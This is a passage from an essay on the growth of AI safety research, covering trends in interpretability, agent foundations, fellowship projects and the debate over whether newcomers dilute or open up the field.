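Some researchers think newcomers have followed the field's leaders too closely. According to the publication Transformer, Dan Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe offered a more everyday explanation in 2024: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza". The surge is a bandwagon like the one Fujimura found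 in cancer research.

Then some of the leaders changed course. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes the MATS mentor Neel Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It now picks problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and tests its progress by experiment. A doctoral student who had chosen reverse-engineering in 2023 would have been halfway through a degree. If newcomers follow leaders after a delay, as students follow salaries in the cobweb model, the number of papers on ambitious reverse-engineering should keep rising for a year or two after the announcement and then fall. The topic counts don't separate the two styles of interpretability, so checking this would require sorting those papers again.

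### The small place of agent foundations

Agent foundations is the topic closest to the field's origins at MIRI. Its researchers use proofs instead of experiments to study questions such as whether a perfectly rational machine would let people switch it off. The topic accounts for 27 conference papers in eight years.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found something similar in an earlier and broader sample of 383 papers, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The fewest papers were on "undesirable behavior", which includes machines that rewrite themselves or resist correction. The most were on noise and outliers, which covers problems such as a classifier that fails because some of its training data are mislabelled.

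Neither count covers LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, where people who work on agent foundations usually write. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this omission in theirs. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at machine-learning conferences. Some already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to. Others did not know how to write such papers or had no time. These reasons were probably most common in the older part of the field, so the conference count will understate that part's work more than newcomers' work.

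Agent foundations is almost certainly a smaller share of the field than it used to be, since thousands of papers on other topics have appeared. But conference papers can't show whether fewer people work on it than ten years ago.

### Do newcomers choose questions that suit conferences?

A small group can study most of the popular topics in months by running experiments on models that already exist. The published record is weak evidence that newcomers choose their questions to please reviewers, because it would look much the same if reviewers alone determined which topics were published.

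Suppose 100 newcomers each write a paper on agent foundations, another 100 each write one on interpretability, and conferences accept 5 of the agent foundations papers and 25 of the interpretability papers. Half of the newcomers chose agent foundations, but only a sixth of the accepted papers are about it. Real newcomers would notice the difference in acceptance rates, and some would switch to interpretability the following year.

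Fellowship projects can help separate the two explanations, because conference reviewers have not filtered them. In December 2026 Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected projects and mentors' research themes from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labelled each by theme. Garg, who had been applying for such positions, treats each project as a senior researcher's bet. Control is a good topic to compare with the conference papers, because only nine of them cover it even though mentors who work on it took part in the latest MATS admissions. If control turned out to be common among projects, reviewers or publishing habits would be keeping it out of the conferences. If a topic were rare in both places, most newcomers would never have had much chance to study it.

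Still, a list of projects shows what mentors offer, which may not be what applicants would have chosen. It also leaves out the doctoral students in ordinary university laboratories, who seem to write many of the conference papers and who depend most on getting them accepted.

There are better tests, and most would be easy to run. ICLR makes rejected submissions public, so researchers could run the same classifier on them to see whether agent foundations is rare among submissions or only among acceptances. They could also compare the topics people work on before and after getting a permanent job. If the need to publish drives the choice of topic, some people should then move to slower or less fashionable questions. A survey could ask newcomers what they would study if they never had to publish again, though they may not know.

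A question that suits conferences can also be the right one to ask. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven experts expected the first human-level AI to resemble current language models. Two of them thought researchers should concentrate on that possibility even if it wasn't the most likely, since nobody can run experiments on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. The two compared this to paying attention to an oncoming truck even though heart disease is more likely to kill you.

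Daniel Filan, another of the experts, urged caution because people's expectations had followed the latest breakthrough. He said that many had recently expected the first generally intelligent machine to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and that when language models arrived, they expected it to look like a language model. Language models have improved greatly since that 2023 interview, so concentrating on them looks like a better choice now than it did then. Filan's point about how people choose still applies, because the systems that are easiest to study this year are also the ones everyone is talking about.

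### Does growth dilute the field or open it up?

People disagree about whether this growth is good for alignment research. Some argue that newcomers make the field less focused on the most serious risks, because universities and conferences reward work that is easy to publish. Others argue that the early field was too closed, and that outsiders bring rigour and take up problems its founders neglected.

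Few people defend the whole dilution view, but several hold part of it. The LessWrong moderator Raymond Arnold worried in 2023 that new users did not share the site's standards of argument. Saphra and Wiegreffe's remark about pizza implies that people will move to a different topic when the money does. The study that classified the conference papers recommends putting more effort into the quality and relevance of safety research, not only into adding papers and researchers. "Safetywashing" would be an extreme form of dilution, in which the work is no longer about safety.

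Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh make the most detailed case for openness. They think tying AI safety to existential risk drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons. They add that it may mislead the public about what the field does, and lead people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe to resist safety measures in general. They would rather treat AI safety as a continuation of the safety engineering that made aircraft and nuclear plants more reliable. They still want research on existential risk to continue, and they expect it to benefit from fresh perspectives.

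Their evidence comes from a search of two large databases of academic papers, completed on 1 November 2023. The search found 2,666 papers, and they added 117 more by following references from 11 influential ones. After reading the papers, they kept 383, which covered a wide range of practical problems.

The sample is broad partly because of how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh built it. They searched for papers on AI or machine learning that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" is a common word in statistics, and much of the research that uses it deals with noisy data, the largest category in the sample. The search also left out the forums where people discuss existential risk most. But they excluded papers that gave no clear safety motive, so the review does show that plenty of researchers were working on some kind of AI safety without belonging to the community that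 Ahmed and colleagues describe, though not what proportion of the field these researchers made up.

Whether such papers dilute the field depends on its definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the simplest one, on which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, they reject definitions that refer to future catastrophes, but they also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. On their definition, a hundred new papers on a medical classifier that fails on noisy scans would enlarge the field without diluting it, though someone who cares only about extinction would find all of them irrelevant.

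The dispute is therefore partly about values and partly about facts. Research on the gravest risks has become more common at the conferences, whereas it should have become rarer if growth were driving out concern for those risks. Papers on scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities and the monitoring of AI systems were almost absent in the early years, and there are now 142 of them. The largest topic in the early years was adversarial robustness, which people can study without any interest in human extinction. The early conference papers were not all motivated by existential concern, so there was little of it there for newcomers to weaken.

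A weaker version of the dilution view could still be true, because those 142 papers are only 6% of the total and some may be superficial. The researchers who compiled the counts considered scoring each paper's importance for the worst risks, but found that language models did this badly and people sometimes disagreed with one another.

The evidence for openness is also mixed. If outsiders took up neglected problems, their arrival should have spread research over more topics. One measure of this spread is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the topics' shares. The score would be 1 if all the papers were on one topic and 17 if they were split equally among 17 topics. The conference papers score 6.1, about the same as if they were split equally among six topics, and the four largest topics account for 73% of the papers. Control, AI welfare and the deliberate creation of misbehaving models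 for study have 16 papers between them, even though most of the growth came from outside the safety organisations.

That test is slightly unfair because the classification puts fairness, ethics and truthfulness in other categories, where outsiders may have done their most original work. A network analysis of more than 6,000 papers found that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly work within their own field, and few people connect the two. If that is right, newcomers have not yet joined the fields. But specialists in any two subjects tend to work with others in their own subject, so this finding alone doesn't prove that safety researchers are unusually closed.

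Transformer's essay offers more direct evidence that insularity does harm. Researchers in natural language processing complain that trainees in mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. The essay also quotes a paper that compares research on scheming AI with studies of ape language fifty years ago, in which scientists read too much into what their animals did. The paper warns of groupthink because most claims about scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. It treats scheming as a serious risk but calls for better evidence. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also one of the largest funders of the community that the essay criticises, so a wish to please the funder is unlikely to explain the criticism.

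These complaints and examples show that outsiders can catch insiders' mistakes, but not that outsiders make fewer, and the pivot penalty gives some reason to doubt that they do. Insularity also saves time. Alex Altair, who leads a small research team, told Transformer that taking on somebody he already knows is far easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. Outside critics take up some of that time, and they help most when they know enough about the subject to recognise when an old method has been given a new name.

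Both views could be right, since the core of the field may be too closed while many of the new papers from outside it are shallow. The conference dataset has the data for a first test, including scores for how central safety is to each paper. If growth dilutes the field, papers from outside the organisations should score lower, and the average score should have fallen as their share rose. But a scoring guide based on familiar safety problems would also give low scores to papers on the neglected problems that outsiders are supposed to bring, so a low score would not always mean a worse paper. Experts from inside and outside the field could therefore read a sample without the authors' names and judge separately how important each question is and how well the paper answers it.
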